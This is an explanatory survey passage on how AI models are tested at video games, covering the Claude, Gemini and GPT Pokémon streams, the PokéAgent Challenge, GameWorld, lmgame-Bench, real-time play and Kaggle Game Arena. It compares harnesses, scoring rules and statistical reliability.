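Anthropic started the trend in early 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and promoted the model's progress in Pokémon Red. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a description of the original setup, the model won the third badge although Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to play the game. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran a livestream also called Claude Plays Pokemon. On March 28, Joel Zhang, an engineer with no connection to Google, started a second stream, Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue.

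By April, Gemini was almost twice as far into the game as Claude, after about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. A Google product lead publicised this but noted that Gemini had "a different agent harness". In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Julian Bradshaw (2025) compared the two harnesses and concluded that the runs could not show which model was better. Zhang agreed, and when asked why Gemini was doing so much better, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

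The caveats got less attention than the wins. Gemini finished the game on May 2, and TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* noted that even Google's chief executive had joined in. In August, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red on a third stream, GPT Plays Pokémon. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* said Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's older o3 model weren't "even close". *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* recounts that Claude didn't finish Pokémon Red until May 2026, with a newer model, Opus 4.7.

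### Hours, steps and actions

The setups differed in almost every respect. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and Zhang's documentation, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describe Gemini's setup. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares the three streams as they were in mid-2025. In the table, "game memory" means values that the harness reads directly from the emulator, such as the player's coordinates.

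| Model and game | What the model saw | Tools and memory | Human intervention | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Screenshot, plus location, walkable squares and team data from game memory | Pathfinder, stored notes, a second Claude as critic | Harness refined before the stream began | Third badge after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | Screenshot with a grid, game memory, text map of explored areas | Helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, added along the way | Harness changed during the run, at least one specific hint | 813 hours |
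| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | As in the final setup of the first run | Both helpers, a critic every 25 turns, regular summaries | None, after one restart | 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5, Red | Screenshot, plus location, team data, money and tile colours | Map built by the model, list of goals, notepad | Not covered in the comparison by Karten and colleagues | 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Screenshot with walkable squares marked | Zoom, stored screenshots, notes, longer button sequences | Harness changed between model versions | Finished in May 2026 |

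The 406.5 hours for Gemini and the 6,470 steps for GPT-5 are different measures. Hours include the time a model spends thinking, so they depend on the speed of the model and its servers. Step counts exclude that time but depend on how much an agent can do in one step. To walk down a 20-square corridor, an agent that presses one button per step needs 20 steps, one that can send five presses at once needs four, and one with a tool that walks to a chosen square needs one.

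Karten and colleagues found no shared definition of "steps", "actions" and "turns" across the projects. TechRadar took GPT-5's steps to be the main character's footsteps, though a step was more likely one turn of the model. It also equated a third of o3's steps with a third of o3's time. The definition matters on Claude's stream too, because the harness let Opus 4.7 send longer button sequences than earlier models. Opus 4.7 took fewer steps than Opus 4.6 for the same progress, but one viewer estimated that it probably needed more button presses.

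Even a common unit would not have made the results comparable, because the models were not solving the same problem. According to Google's report, Gemini struggled to use the raw pixels of the screen, so the harness had to translate the necessary information into text. For part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and Gemini played roughly as well without them. This was one informal test, but it suggests that Gemini was largely playing a text game and that its results depended on how well Zhang's software described the screen. The prompt also contained general gameplay tips and an instruction to explore, according to the description of the harness reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

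Even Gemini's two runs can't be compared directly. The second took half as long, but by then Zhang had finished developing the harness and Google had updated the model. In the second run, Gemini was also prompted to act like someone new to the game, which may have reduced its mistakes about what was happening. That run also included an optional dungeon that Gemini had skipped in the first.

Zhang intervened substantially in the first run. In April he added the route-planning helper, a second copy of Gemini with its own prompt, which enabled the agent to solve a maze where it had been stuck. He writes that his only specific hint was that Gemini had to talk to a character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game. But Bradshaw reports that Zhang also told Gemini to stay on a particular floor of the maze, and that it left anyway.

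The second run also had a false start. It began on May 17, but Zhang restarted it on May 22 so that viewers could watch Gemini alongside a new Claude model. The published 406.5 hours exclude the first five days. Zhang also planned to improve the harness and start again if a technical limitation left Gemini permanently stuck, so the published time could also have excluded a failed attempt.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

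Karten and colleagues proposed replacing these separate projects with a standard test, the PokéAgent Challenge. They tried it out as a competition at NeurIPS 2025 and described it in a March 2026 paper. The challenge has two tracks, one for battles between agents and one for finishing part of a Pokémon game quickly.

The Battling Track uses Pokémon Showdown, an open-source simulator in which two players each command a team of creatures. The players choose their moves at the same time and can't see everything about the other team. A battle lasts about 20 to 100 turns, with about nine possible actions per turn. The organisers run a separate server for AI agents, provide their own programs as opponents, and release more than 20 million recorded or reconstructed battles for training.

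Their main rating comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each agent a strength θ and calculates its chance of winning as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

An agent whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance of winning. The organisers fit the strengths to each agent's whole record and use bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. Elo ratings are noisier because they change after every game. Across 1.6 million matches, different rating methods agreed on the top three agents but ranked the rest differently.

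The Speedrunning Track uses Pokémon Emerald and runs from the opening town to the defeat of the first gym leader. The organisers divide this route into 15 milestones and score agents first by the share they reach. They rank agents that reach all 15 by time and break ties by the number of actions. Each set of button presses an agent sends counts as one action, however many presses it contains.

The environment supplies the screen and limited data about the player's team, but not the state of puzzles or the positions of moving obstacles. It also runs in real time, whereas the game on the livestreams waited for the model's next action. The average human player in the organisers' tests needed 1 hour 22 minutes for the route, and the best speedrunner 18 minutes.

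The organisers also published a harness for language models. A central program plans the route and calls tools for pressing buttons, finding paths and retrieving notes. It can pass battles and gym puzzles to specialised copies of the model. Another copy checks whether the agent has completed an objective, and another looks for the cause when the agent gets stuck. The harness regularly shortens the history so the model's context doesn't fill up. The organisers left out access to Pokémon wikis because the agent sometimes did worse with it, for example by applying advice meant for a different version of the game.

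### What the competition shows about harness and model

More than 100 teams took part in the competition. Of the 22 with valid entries in the Speedrunning Track, six reached all 15 milestones. The table compares four of them with people and with the organisers' harness.

| Player | Time (h:min:s) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18:00 | |
| Heatz, 1st place | 0:40:13 | Neural network that learned from scripts written by a language model, then improved through play |
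| Hamburg PokéRunners, 2nd | 1:14:43 | Reinforcement learning |
| Average human | 1:22:05 | |
| Anthonys, 3rd | 1:29:17 | Language model with a route-finding program |
| Deepest, 5th | 2:04:29 | Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools and a guidebook |
| Organisers' harness | about 2:24 on average | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The ranking would change if the organisers ranked teams by number of actions. Deepest needed 649, the fewest of all six finishers, while Heatz needed 1,608. But Deepest took about 11.5 seconds per action and Heatz 1.5, because a small trained network runs much faster than a language model. The organisers reported both time and actions for every team, which avoided the confusion between hours and steps that made the livestreams hard to compare.

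The harness mattered a great deal. Karten and colleagues report that leading models without one completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered around, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, also did poorly, because the agents lost track of their progress.

The model mattered as well. The organisers ran five models in their own harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fastest run took more than two and a half times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average. GPT-5.2 came between the Claude and Gemini models. Only the model changed in this comparison, unlike in the livestreams. The comparison still measures a model's speed along with its decisions. A single harness may also suit some models better than others, as OpenAI argued about ARC-AGI-3 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*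 (2026).

A good harness can make up for a weaker model. Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished about 20 minutes faster than the newer Gemini 3 Flash did on average in the organisers' harness. Part of this may be luck. Deepest's guidebook also gave the model an advantage by recommending the starting creature with the best chance against the first gym leader and including pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise.

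Battles provide more direct numbers. Gemma3-1B, a very small model, had an expected win rate of 29% when the researchers only prompted it to choose moves, and 53% with a harness that searched several moves ahead. Gemini 3 Flash reached 71% without the harness. Adding the harness to Gemma3-1B therefore added 24 percentage points, while switching to the much stronger model added 42. These figures don't give a general ratio between the two gains, because the harness might add much less to a model that already plans well. A ratio makes even less sense on the Emerald route, where neither the models nor the harness could make progress alone.

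The competition ranked complete agents rather than models. It fixed the game and the scoring but let teams build their own harnesses, and the agents used different information. Anthonys read the walkable squares from the game's memory, while Deepest's route-finder used only squares the agent had already seen. The strongest entries in both tracks did not rely on a language model to choose each move. In the battles, the top teams used reinforcement learning or search, and some language-model agents ran out of time. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with much longer time limits.

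Stopping at the first gym keeps the test affordable but removes much of what made the game difficult in the livestreams. An agent that reaches the first badge in two hours has not shown that it can keep useful notes for weeks or solve the boulder puzzles near the end of the game.

### The case for the livestreams

The livestreams support Kapoor and colleagues' argument that long runs reveal failures hidden by a score. Claude Opus 4.5 needed only 29,000 steps to reach one office building, then spent more than 50,000 steps inside because it kept dismissing the key card on the floor as unimportant. Google reported that once Gemini's history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

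The streams also gave some evidence of progress between models. Opus 4.5 took about 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, and Opus 4.6 took about 30,000. Luck and changes to the harness may explain part of the difference, but the newer model was probably better too. Opus 4.6 then got stuck there for months because it couldn't see the switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 could see them, even without the zoom tool that Hershey had added. Nobody appears to have tested Opus 4.6 in the new harness, so we can't be sure how much the other changes helped.

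Some of the developers were open about these problems. In his documentation, Zhang describes his changes, explains the help Gemini received and asks readers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. Claude's stream has a partial public list of changes. One reader objected to Bradshaw's criticism, arguing that nobody had claimed the streams were a rigorous test and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was an achievement. That is a good defence of the experiments, but it doesn't justify headlines that ranked the models.

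A rigorous version would have been hard to run at the time. Bradshaw estimated that it would take at least ten full playthroughs, perhaps a year of play, by which time there would be new models. Pokémon's fame was also useful. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* observes that less familiar games may be better tests but can't attract a thousand viewers late on a Friday night.

### How models play Pokémon now

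By 2026, models needed much less help. After criticism of his elaborate harness, Zhang had Gemini finish the game with harnesses that gave it progressively less help. Around March 2026, Gemini beat Pokémon Blue without the text map, the ready-made helpers or data on which squares were walkable, although it could still write its own programs to find routes. According to Gitpedia's *Continual harness*, the Gemini Plays Pokémon harness is now open source, so other researchers can run it with other models.

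A model can also build much of the harness itself. *Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts without stored knowledge or specialised tools. As it plays, it writes reusable programs, saves facts and revises its own instructions. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, it reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as an agent with a hand-made harness. Researchers can give every model the same starting software in such a test, but the harnesses will differ by the end because each model builds its own.

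Some models still get extensive help. In September 2026, Downing reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, a decision model that is not a language model, finished the game in under a week. Jev picked its actions from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. Writing such a list is part of playing the game, so the result reflects Jev, the list and the coach together.

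Models can now finish a Pokémon game using only what appears on the screen. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from game memory. In July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness, on the GPT Plays Pokémon stream. Months earlier, Karten and colleagues had found that leading models made almost no progress without extensive support.

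A "vision-only" run can still use a harness, because the term describes only what the model sees. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu (2026) examined nine public Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some that claimed to rely on the screen also read coordinates from the game's memory. Hu also notes that Anthropic did not publish the code, number of steps, cost or number of attempts for its FireRed run.

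Hu therefore built a harness of about 800 lines and published it with the complete logs. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the history. The model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, and the run cost $65.40. This single run covered only the beginning of the game, so it supports Anthropic's claim but doesn't confirm that Fable 5 can finish FireRed in this harness.

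The result is also not comparable with the PokéAgent times. The game's internal clock advanced by only about 19 minutes in a session of nearly seven hours, so the game was apparently stopped for most of the time the model was thinking, although Hu describes it as running in real time. Fable 5 also didn't rely on the screen alone, since its notes at turn 78 already included an errand that didn't come up in the game until turn 219.

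## Video-game suites with a fixed interface: GameWorld and lmgame-Bench

The PokéAgent Challenge fixed the game and let each team build its own harness. Two other projects test every model on several games with the same harness, but they differ in how much that harness helps. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) uses six well-known games and offers software that describes the screen in words and keeps notes for the model. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has models play 34 browser games from screenshots.

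### How GameWorld runs and scores a game

GameWorld has eight endless runners, eight platform games, seven arcade games, seven puzzles and four simulations. The games include Flappy Bird, Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a clone of Minecraft. Each game has five tasks, 170 in all. Each task has an instruction, a starting state, a target and a limit of 100 actions.

The harness sends every model a prompt with the same four parts: the rules, the controls, the task and the format for answers. Some of the rules sections also contain advice. The Pac-Man rules recommend luring ghosts into corners, and those for the shop simulation Monkey Mart explain where everything in the shop is. All models get the same advice, so it doesn't favour any of them, but the scores show how well they play with that help.

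A model can act through either of two interfaces. It can operate the keyboard and mouse directly, for example by clicking at a particular pixel, or it can choose a named action such as "jump right", which a fixed table translates into key presses. The same name therefore always produces the same keys. Both interfaces allow one action per step.

GameWorld pauses the game while the model computes its next action, so a slow model faces the same situation as a fast one. Ouyang and colleagues also added code to each game that reports its internal state, such as the score, the player's position and the number of lives. They chose 233 such values, about seven per game. The harness for Gemini's Pokémon run passed similar data to the model, but in GameWorld only the scoring program receives it. Many earlier benchmarks scored games using software that reads text from the screen or another model that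 evaluates the images, and both can misread what happened.

Suppose the task is to collect ten coins in a Super Mario level. One step works like this:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and pauses the game.
2. It sends the model the screenshot, the prompt and a record of the most recent steps.
3. The model answers "jump right". With the other interface, it would ask for the up and right arrow keys together.
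4. The game resumes, and the harness carries out the action for a fixed time, usually 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.
5. The scoring program reads the game's state and finds that Mario has eight coins.

The program then calculates the model's progress from the best value so far:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{best value} - \text{starting value}}{\text{target} - \text{starting value}} = \frac{8-0}{10-0} = 80\%.$$

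If Mario loses his last life, the game restarts and the model continues with the rest of its 100 actions. If it collects only six coins the second time, its progress stays at 80%.

This rule prevents one early accident from ruining a run, but it turns the score into the best of several attempts. In 100 actions, a model may get many attempts at a game that kills the player quickly but only one at a slow puzzle. High progress also doesn't mean the model was about to finish. In the Minecraft clone, one agent gathered 90% of the required resources but ran out of actions.

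### What the 18 agents scored

Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 models, five of them with both interfaces, which gave 18 agents. The table lists average progress, with the number of tasks completed, out of 170, in brackets.

| Model | Named actions | Keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.9% (36) | |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.6% (35) | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.3% (35) | 38.3% (33) |
| Seed 1.8 | 39.0% (34) | 39.8% (34) |
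| Kimi K2.5 | 37.4% (32) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | | 36.1% (28) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 36.0% (28) | |
| OpenAI Computer Use | | 35.8% (28) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.4% (28) | 33.6% (27) |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | | 31.1% (21) |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 30.8% (23) | 31.4% (24) |
| GLM-4.6V | 30.8% (24) | |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 30.6% (21) | 30.8% (22) |

The best agent completed 36 of the 170 tasks. A student who had never seen the games completed 94, and another who had studied the rules and practised the controls completed 131. These human baselines are rough because each comes from one person. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence of how far current models are behind people.

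Switching interfaces changed a model's overall progress by at most 1.8 points, while the models differed from one another by up to 11. Ready-made tools made a much larger difference in Pokémon, but here both interfaces give the model the same screenshot and leave the planning to it. The interface probably matters more in some games than in others. Claude's progress on puzzles, for example, rose from 43.8% with keyboard and mouse to 51.5% with named actions. In Minesweeper, a named action lets the model give a square's label instead of working out where to click.

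Ouyang and colleagues also grouped the games by the main ability they require. The agents did comparatively well at strategy puzzles and quick-reaction games. They did worse in open-ended simulations and, more surprisingly, in simple timing games such as Breakout. Even when a game pauses, the model has to judge from still pictures when to act. In Flappy Bird, two consecutive screenshots can look almost identical even though the bird should flap in one and wait in the other.

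The weakest agents averaged about 31% progress, but the results include no random player, so readers can't tell how much of that progress could come from pressing keys at random.

### Reruns, memory and invalid actions

To see how stable the scores are, the team ran the entire benchmark ten times for each of four agents.

| Agent | Average progress | Standard deviation between reruns |
|---|---|---|
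| Qwen3-VL 30B, keyboard and mouse | 30.9% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, named actions | 30.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, keyboard and mouse | 30.4% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, named actions | 30.1% | 0.5 |

This spread is small for an agent test, because chance differences largely cancel out over 170 tasks, but it still matters for close rankings. If the other models vary by about one point, a gap of less than about 2.8 points between two single runs could be luck. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over GPT-5.2, Claude and Seed is smaller than that. The larger Qwen model also showed no advantage in the reruns, despite having nearly eight times as many parameters as the smaller one.

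The team reran only these two open models because of the cost. One full run cost about $5 with Qwen3-VL-Plus operating the keyboard and mouse, and $244 with Claude using named actions. Ten runs of that Claude agent would cost about $2,400.

A test of memory had less clear results. The team gave the larger Qwen model a record of none, one or two of its previous steps. Two steps of history more than doubled the length of the prompt and made each step at least 50% slower. Average progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with keyboard and mouse. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a list of named actions is easier to interpret than a list of key presses and clicks. This is plausible, but the rise is no larger than the usual variation between reruns, and confirming the fall would require repeated runs. Two steps are also too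 few to show the effect of a long memory.

The harness treats an answer as invalid and ignores it if it contains no usable command or a command the game doesn't allow, such as a mouse click in a keyboard game. For 15 of the 18 agents, fewer than one in a thousand actions were invalid. GLM-4.6V was the main exception at 8.3%, mostly because it wrote ordinary text or an unfinished command. Its low score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format.

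### lmgame-Bench: scores with and without help

lmgame-Bench tested 13 models on Super Mario Bros, Tetris, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048, Sokoban and Ace Attorney. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Ace Attorney, the player is a defence lawyer who looks for contradictions in witnesses' testimony.

Playing from screenshots alone, the models did no better than a random player in 40% of the test runs. lmgame-Bench therefore includes two modules that a tester can switch on or off. The perception module turns the screen into text. In the four grid games, it takes the board from the game's own data and lists the objects, for example "Box at (2,3)". In Mario and Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 describes the image. The memory module stores recent positions and actions, and o3 adds comments on what went wrong. With both modules,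 86.7% of the runs beat the random player.

The table shows five models' scores, first without the modules and then with them. Most are averages of three runs, but the Ace Attorney scores and most of o3's come from single runs. The 2048 scores appear to be logarithmic, so a score 10 higher means about twice as many points in the game.

| Game | Random player | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
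|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 4.3 | 1.3 → 5.3 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Tetris | 10.2 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 13.0 → 16.3 | 12.3 → 23.3 | 15.0 → 25.3 | 31 → 42 |
| 2048 | 100.4 | 70.4 → 106.7 | 114.2 → 113.3 | 120.5 → 117.3 | 97.6 → 120.6 | 128.2 → 128.0 |
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | 59 → 147 | 126 → 484 | 177 → 416 | 111 → 487 | 106 → 647 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 7 | 8 → 7 | 2 → 4 | 8 → 16 |
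| Super Mario Bros | 987 | 1,028 → 2,047 | 1,430 → 1,419 | 1,025 → 1,498 | 1,348 → 1,448 | 1,955 → 3,445 |

The average improvement was statistically significant in every game except Mario, where scores varied widely between runs. In Candy Crush, the modules changed the models' ranking. Without the modules, Gemini had the highest score of these five models and o3 scored below the random player, but o3 was far ahead with them.

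The researchers tested the modules separately in two games. In Sokoban, nearly all of the gain came from perception. Memory alone did not improve Gemini's score, but giving it the board as text raised the score from 1.0 to 6.0. In 2048, memory mattered more for the weaker models. It raised GPT-4o's score from 70.4 to 107.0, while perception alone raised it only to 73.3. A random player scored 100.4, so memory took GPT-4o from much worse than random to slightly better.

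Using o3 inside the modules complicates the comparison. When a weak model plays with o3's descriptions and advice, its score partly reflects o3's ability, and o3 is also one of the ranked models. This is less of a problem for perception in the grid games, where the text comes straight from the game.

### Standard prompts

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Two computer-science graduate students each wrote a prompt for the game 2048, and o4-mini averaged 4,432 points with one and 3,680 with the other. To reduce such differences, *lmgame-Bench* uses DSPy, a tool that rewrites a prompt, tests it in the game and keeps changes that raise the score. Five models generated rewrites, and the researchers kept the version with the highest average score across the models under test, so no model got a prompt made only for it.

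After this treatment, the gap between the two prompts shrank by 34 to 64% for the three models tested. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only three runs per prompt, and o4-mini's scores with the first prompt had a standard deviation of 1,096 points, more than the original gap of 752.

A training experiment in the same paper is a more striking example of how much instructions matter. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on Sokoban and found that its success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shopping task, rose from 7.0% to 19.1%. They took this as evidence that skills from games carry over to practical work. But the 7.0% came from a prompt that told the model to write out its thoughts first. Without that instruction, the untrained model succeeded 37.9% of the time, a far larger gain than the training produced. The prompt accounts for less of the gains on Blocksworld,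 a puzzle about stacking blocks. In the version that shows the blocks as a table, success rose from 9.0% to 29.5% with training, while the untrained model managed only 12.8% without the instruction. The training did not improve performance on school mathematics or database queries.

### Checking whether a model already knows the game

Ace Attorney has a fixed story, and fans have published transcripts of it. To test whether models had memorised them, the researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases. They then used Sentence-BERT to measure how close each answer was in meaning to the real script. Models whose answers were closer to the script tended to score higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77.

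The researchers then made memorised text less useful. They replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", rewrote the background and the main contradictions, told the model to forget the game, and required it to explain the cause and the evidence behind each action. In tests of six models, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62. They report that it disappeared, but with only six models, a correlation must be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the result can't show that memory had stopped mattering.

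The correlation may also arise because stronger models both remember more text and argue better. Comparing each model's score before and after changing only the names, as in the renamed version of Slay the Spire, would be more informative. The researchers changed the names and also demanded more careful reasoning, so it is impossible to tell which change affected the scores.

For Mario, they shuffled the first ten frames of a level and asked models to restore the order. The best model placed 31% of the frames correctly, compared with 9% for random guesses. The researchers found no significant link between this accuracy and game scores, and concluded that memory of the level's appearance was not a major factor in the scores. This test is weak too, because a model could work out the order from Mario's movement without having seen the level before.

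lmgame-Bench did not test the other four games for contamination, arguing that they have too many possible positions for the training data to cover. A model therefore can't have memorised every position, but it could still have learned strategy advice from its training data. The prompts for 2048 include such advice anyway.

In *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) pair famous games with less familiar open-source games of the same kind: Super Mario with SuperTux, Pokémon with Tuxemon, and Mario Kart with SuperTuxKart. If models depended heavily on published routes, they should do better at the famous game in each pair. Agents came closest to human world-record times on SuperTux, where some runs took only 18% longer than the record. This suggests that models can find good routes without decades of published advice. But fewer people compete to set records in SuperTux than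 in Mario, so its record may be easier to approach.

### How much a test should help the model see

The case for a perception module is clearest in Sokoban. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very poorly when it received only screenshots, but much better when it received the same kind of puzzle as text. A large part of its difficulty had therefore been reading the board, and a test with screenshots alone would have understated its ability to plan. Text also allows tests of models that can't process images, such as Grok 3 mini, which came second in Sokoban with a score of 5.7.

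The opposing argument is that people don't play these games from a list of coordinates. A model that solves Sokoban this way has shown that it can plan a route through a known grid, but not that it can play the game on a screen. The module's designer also decides which objects to list, and may leave out something that matters. GameWorld avoids this problem, but its scores are harder to interpret. If an agent walks into a wall, it may have misread the picture, planned badly or held a key for too long. Ouyang and colleagues looked for such causes in the models' written reasoning. This can be informative, but it doesn't isolate one ability as a controlled test does.

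With named actions, *GameWorld* removes some of the work of operating the controls but leaves perception to the model. As *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out, an agent that uses named actions gets different support from one that operates a keyboard and mouse, so a fair comparison has to establish which part of each system perceives, plans, remembers and acts.

The best solution is to test each model with and without text help and compare the scores. A large gain from text, as with Gemini in Sokoban, points to poor perception. If a model fails both tests, as GPT-4o did, better perception alone won't fix it. Claims about how well a model plays the actual game should be based on its score without help. Testing without help is also becoming more practical, now that newer models have finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots.

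### What a paused game conceals

Both benchmarks normally pause the game while the model thinks. In *Lmgame Bench*, a set of slides on their project, Hu, Huo and colleagues explain that they pause Mario because models respond slowly. The model specifies an action and its duration, such as jumping for ten frames. Pausing removes the penalty for slow answers but doesn't make the game easy. Models could correctly describe a pipe and plan to jump over it, yet choose the wrong duration for the jump. They also saw only one image after each action, so they couldn't tell how high Mario had been during it.

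GameWorld also has a real-time version in which the game keeps running. All four agents tested made more progress in this version than in the paused one, which seems odd at first.

| Agent | Seconds per step | Progress in real time | Progress when paused, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B, keyboard and mouse | 6.2 | 33.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, keyboard and mouse | 2.4 | 33.0% | 30.9% |
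| Qwen3-VL 235B, named actions | 6.4 | 34.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, named actions | 3.4 | 32.9% | 30.7% |

The limit of 100 actions explains this. In the paused version, 100 actions of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds add up to 20 to 50 seconds of play. In the real-time version, the larger Qwen model takes more than six seconds per step, so the game runs for over ten minutes. During that time, a falling block can land or a shop assistant can stock the shelves without any action from the model. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores. A fair comparison would give both versions the same amount of game time.

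*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that GPT-6 Astra's pass rate dropped sharply when its games kept running, which is a better sign of what pausing can hide.

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in a four-player shooting game. In most multi-agent tests, the game waits until every agent has answered, but in ROAR the game and the agents run separately. The game advances at fixed intervals and stores the latest view for each agent. When an agent finishes thinking, the game carries out its action at the next update and the agent picks up the newest view. Until then, the game uses a default action. If the game advanced ten times a second, an agent that needed six seconds to answer would spend about 60 updates on the default action, and its answer would be based on a view six seconds old.

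Wang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B, in matches of up to five minutes. When the agents had to cooperate to collect coins, all of the models did worse in real time than in the turn-based version. When the agents fought each other, the stronger models could lose some of their lead over the weaker ones in real time. A turn-based test can therefore exaggerate the practical advantage of a model that reasons well but slowly. The researchers also tried putting one controller in charge of the team and adding more elaborate harnesses, which could improve coordination and reasoning, but the extra delay could cancel out the benefit.

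Real-time scores are harder to reproduce. ROAR's response times for the commercial models include delays from the internet connection and the developer's servers, while the open models ran on the researchers' own graphics processor. The same model could play worse on a day when its servers are busy. A real-time test should at least report how long each answer took. A tester could also pause the game while the model responds, then advance it by a fixed amount for each token the model wrote, which would penalise long deliberation without depending on server speed.

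SpeedrunBench also has a setting in which response time doesn't matter. The agent writes a complete list of button presses for a level, the software replays it, and the agent receives the result and edits the list, usually for 200 rounds. The score is the number of frames needed to reach the goal, so the benchmark can distinguish between agents that all finish. The task is to find the best fixed sequence of button presses, which was a loophole when the Brute did it in Atari.

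The starting point mattered a great deal. Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven models a slow but successful run of 9,498 frames to improve, and none got below 8,412 frames. When six models started the same level from scratch, five finished it about four to five times faster than they had from the slow run.

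## Opponents and rules: Kaggle Game Arena and Valet

Collecting ten coins in Super Mario is the same goal for every model. In a game against another player, a model's result also depends on the opponent's strength, so researchers have to decide who plays whom, how often, and how to turn wins and losses into a ranking. They also have to agree on the rules, which is difficult for card games whose rules vary from place to place.

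### An exhibition and a ranking

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, launched Kaggle Game Arena, where language models play strategy games against each other, starting with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced that the game environments and harnesses were open source, so outsiders can inspect how each model receives the game and returns its moves. Kaggle also streams some matches and offers replays, according to the forum thread *Chess Discussions*.

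The launch included a three-day knockout between eight models. A knockout is a poor way to rank players, because even a model with a 70% chance of winning each match would win the three in a row needed for the title only 34% of the time. Google therefore based the official ranking on an all-play-all schedule, in which every model plays every other model many times. According to the launch post, each pair would play over a hundred matches, but the organisers later gave the number as "40+" in a statement quoted by Chessdom. OpenAI's o3 won the knockout and also came first in the ranking, with an estimated human chess rating of 1,686. Grok 4 was second with 1,395.

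The models played from text alone, without tools or any way to check whether a move was legal. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025), a framework for similar tests, instead lists every legal move in the prompt. This matters because a language model may lose track of the board. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of naming an illegal move each turn, and a game takes 40 turns. If the first illegal move loses the game, the model forfeits 33% of its games, however well it plays otherwise. If it gets one retry per turn, with the same 1% chance of error, it forfeits only 0.4%. Neither Google's launch post nor the long November 2026 paper on Game Arena gives the number of retries, so readers have to look for it in the harness code.

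*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* proposes measuring the two abilities separately. Its model first estimates how likely a game is to end early, for example through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and then who wins the games that end properly.

### Ten games and 39 models

Google added poker and Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. In Werewolf, players try to identify hidden enemies through conversation. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess and Werewolf rankings.

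By November, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, could report 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their ten games no longer include Werewolf:

- Chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, where both players see the whole board.
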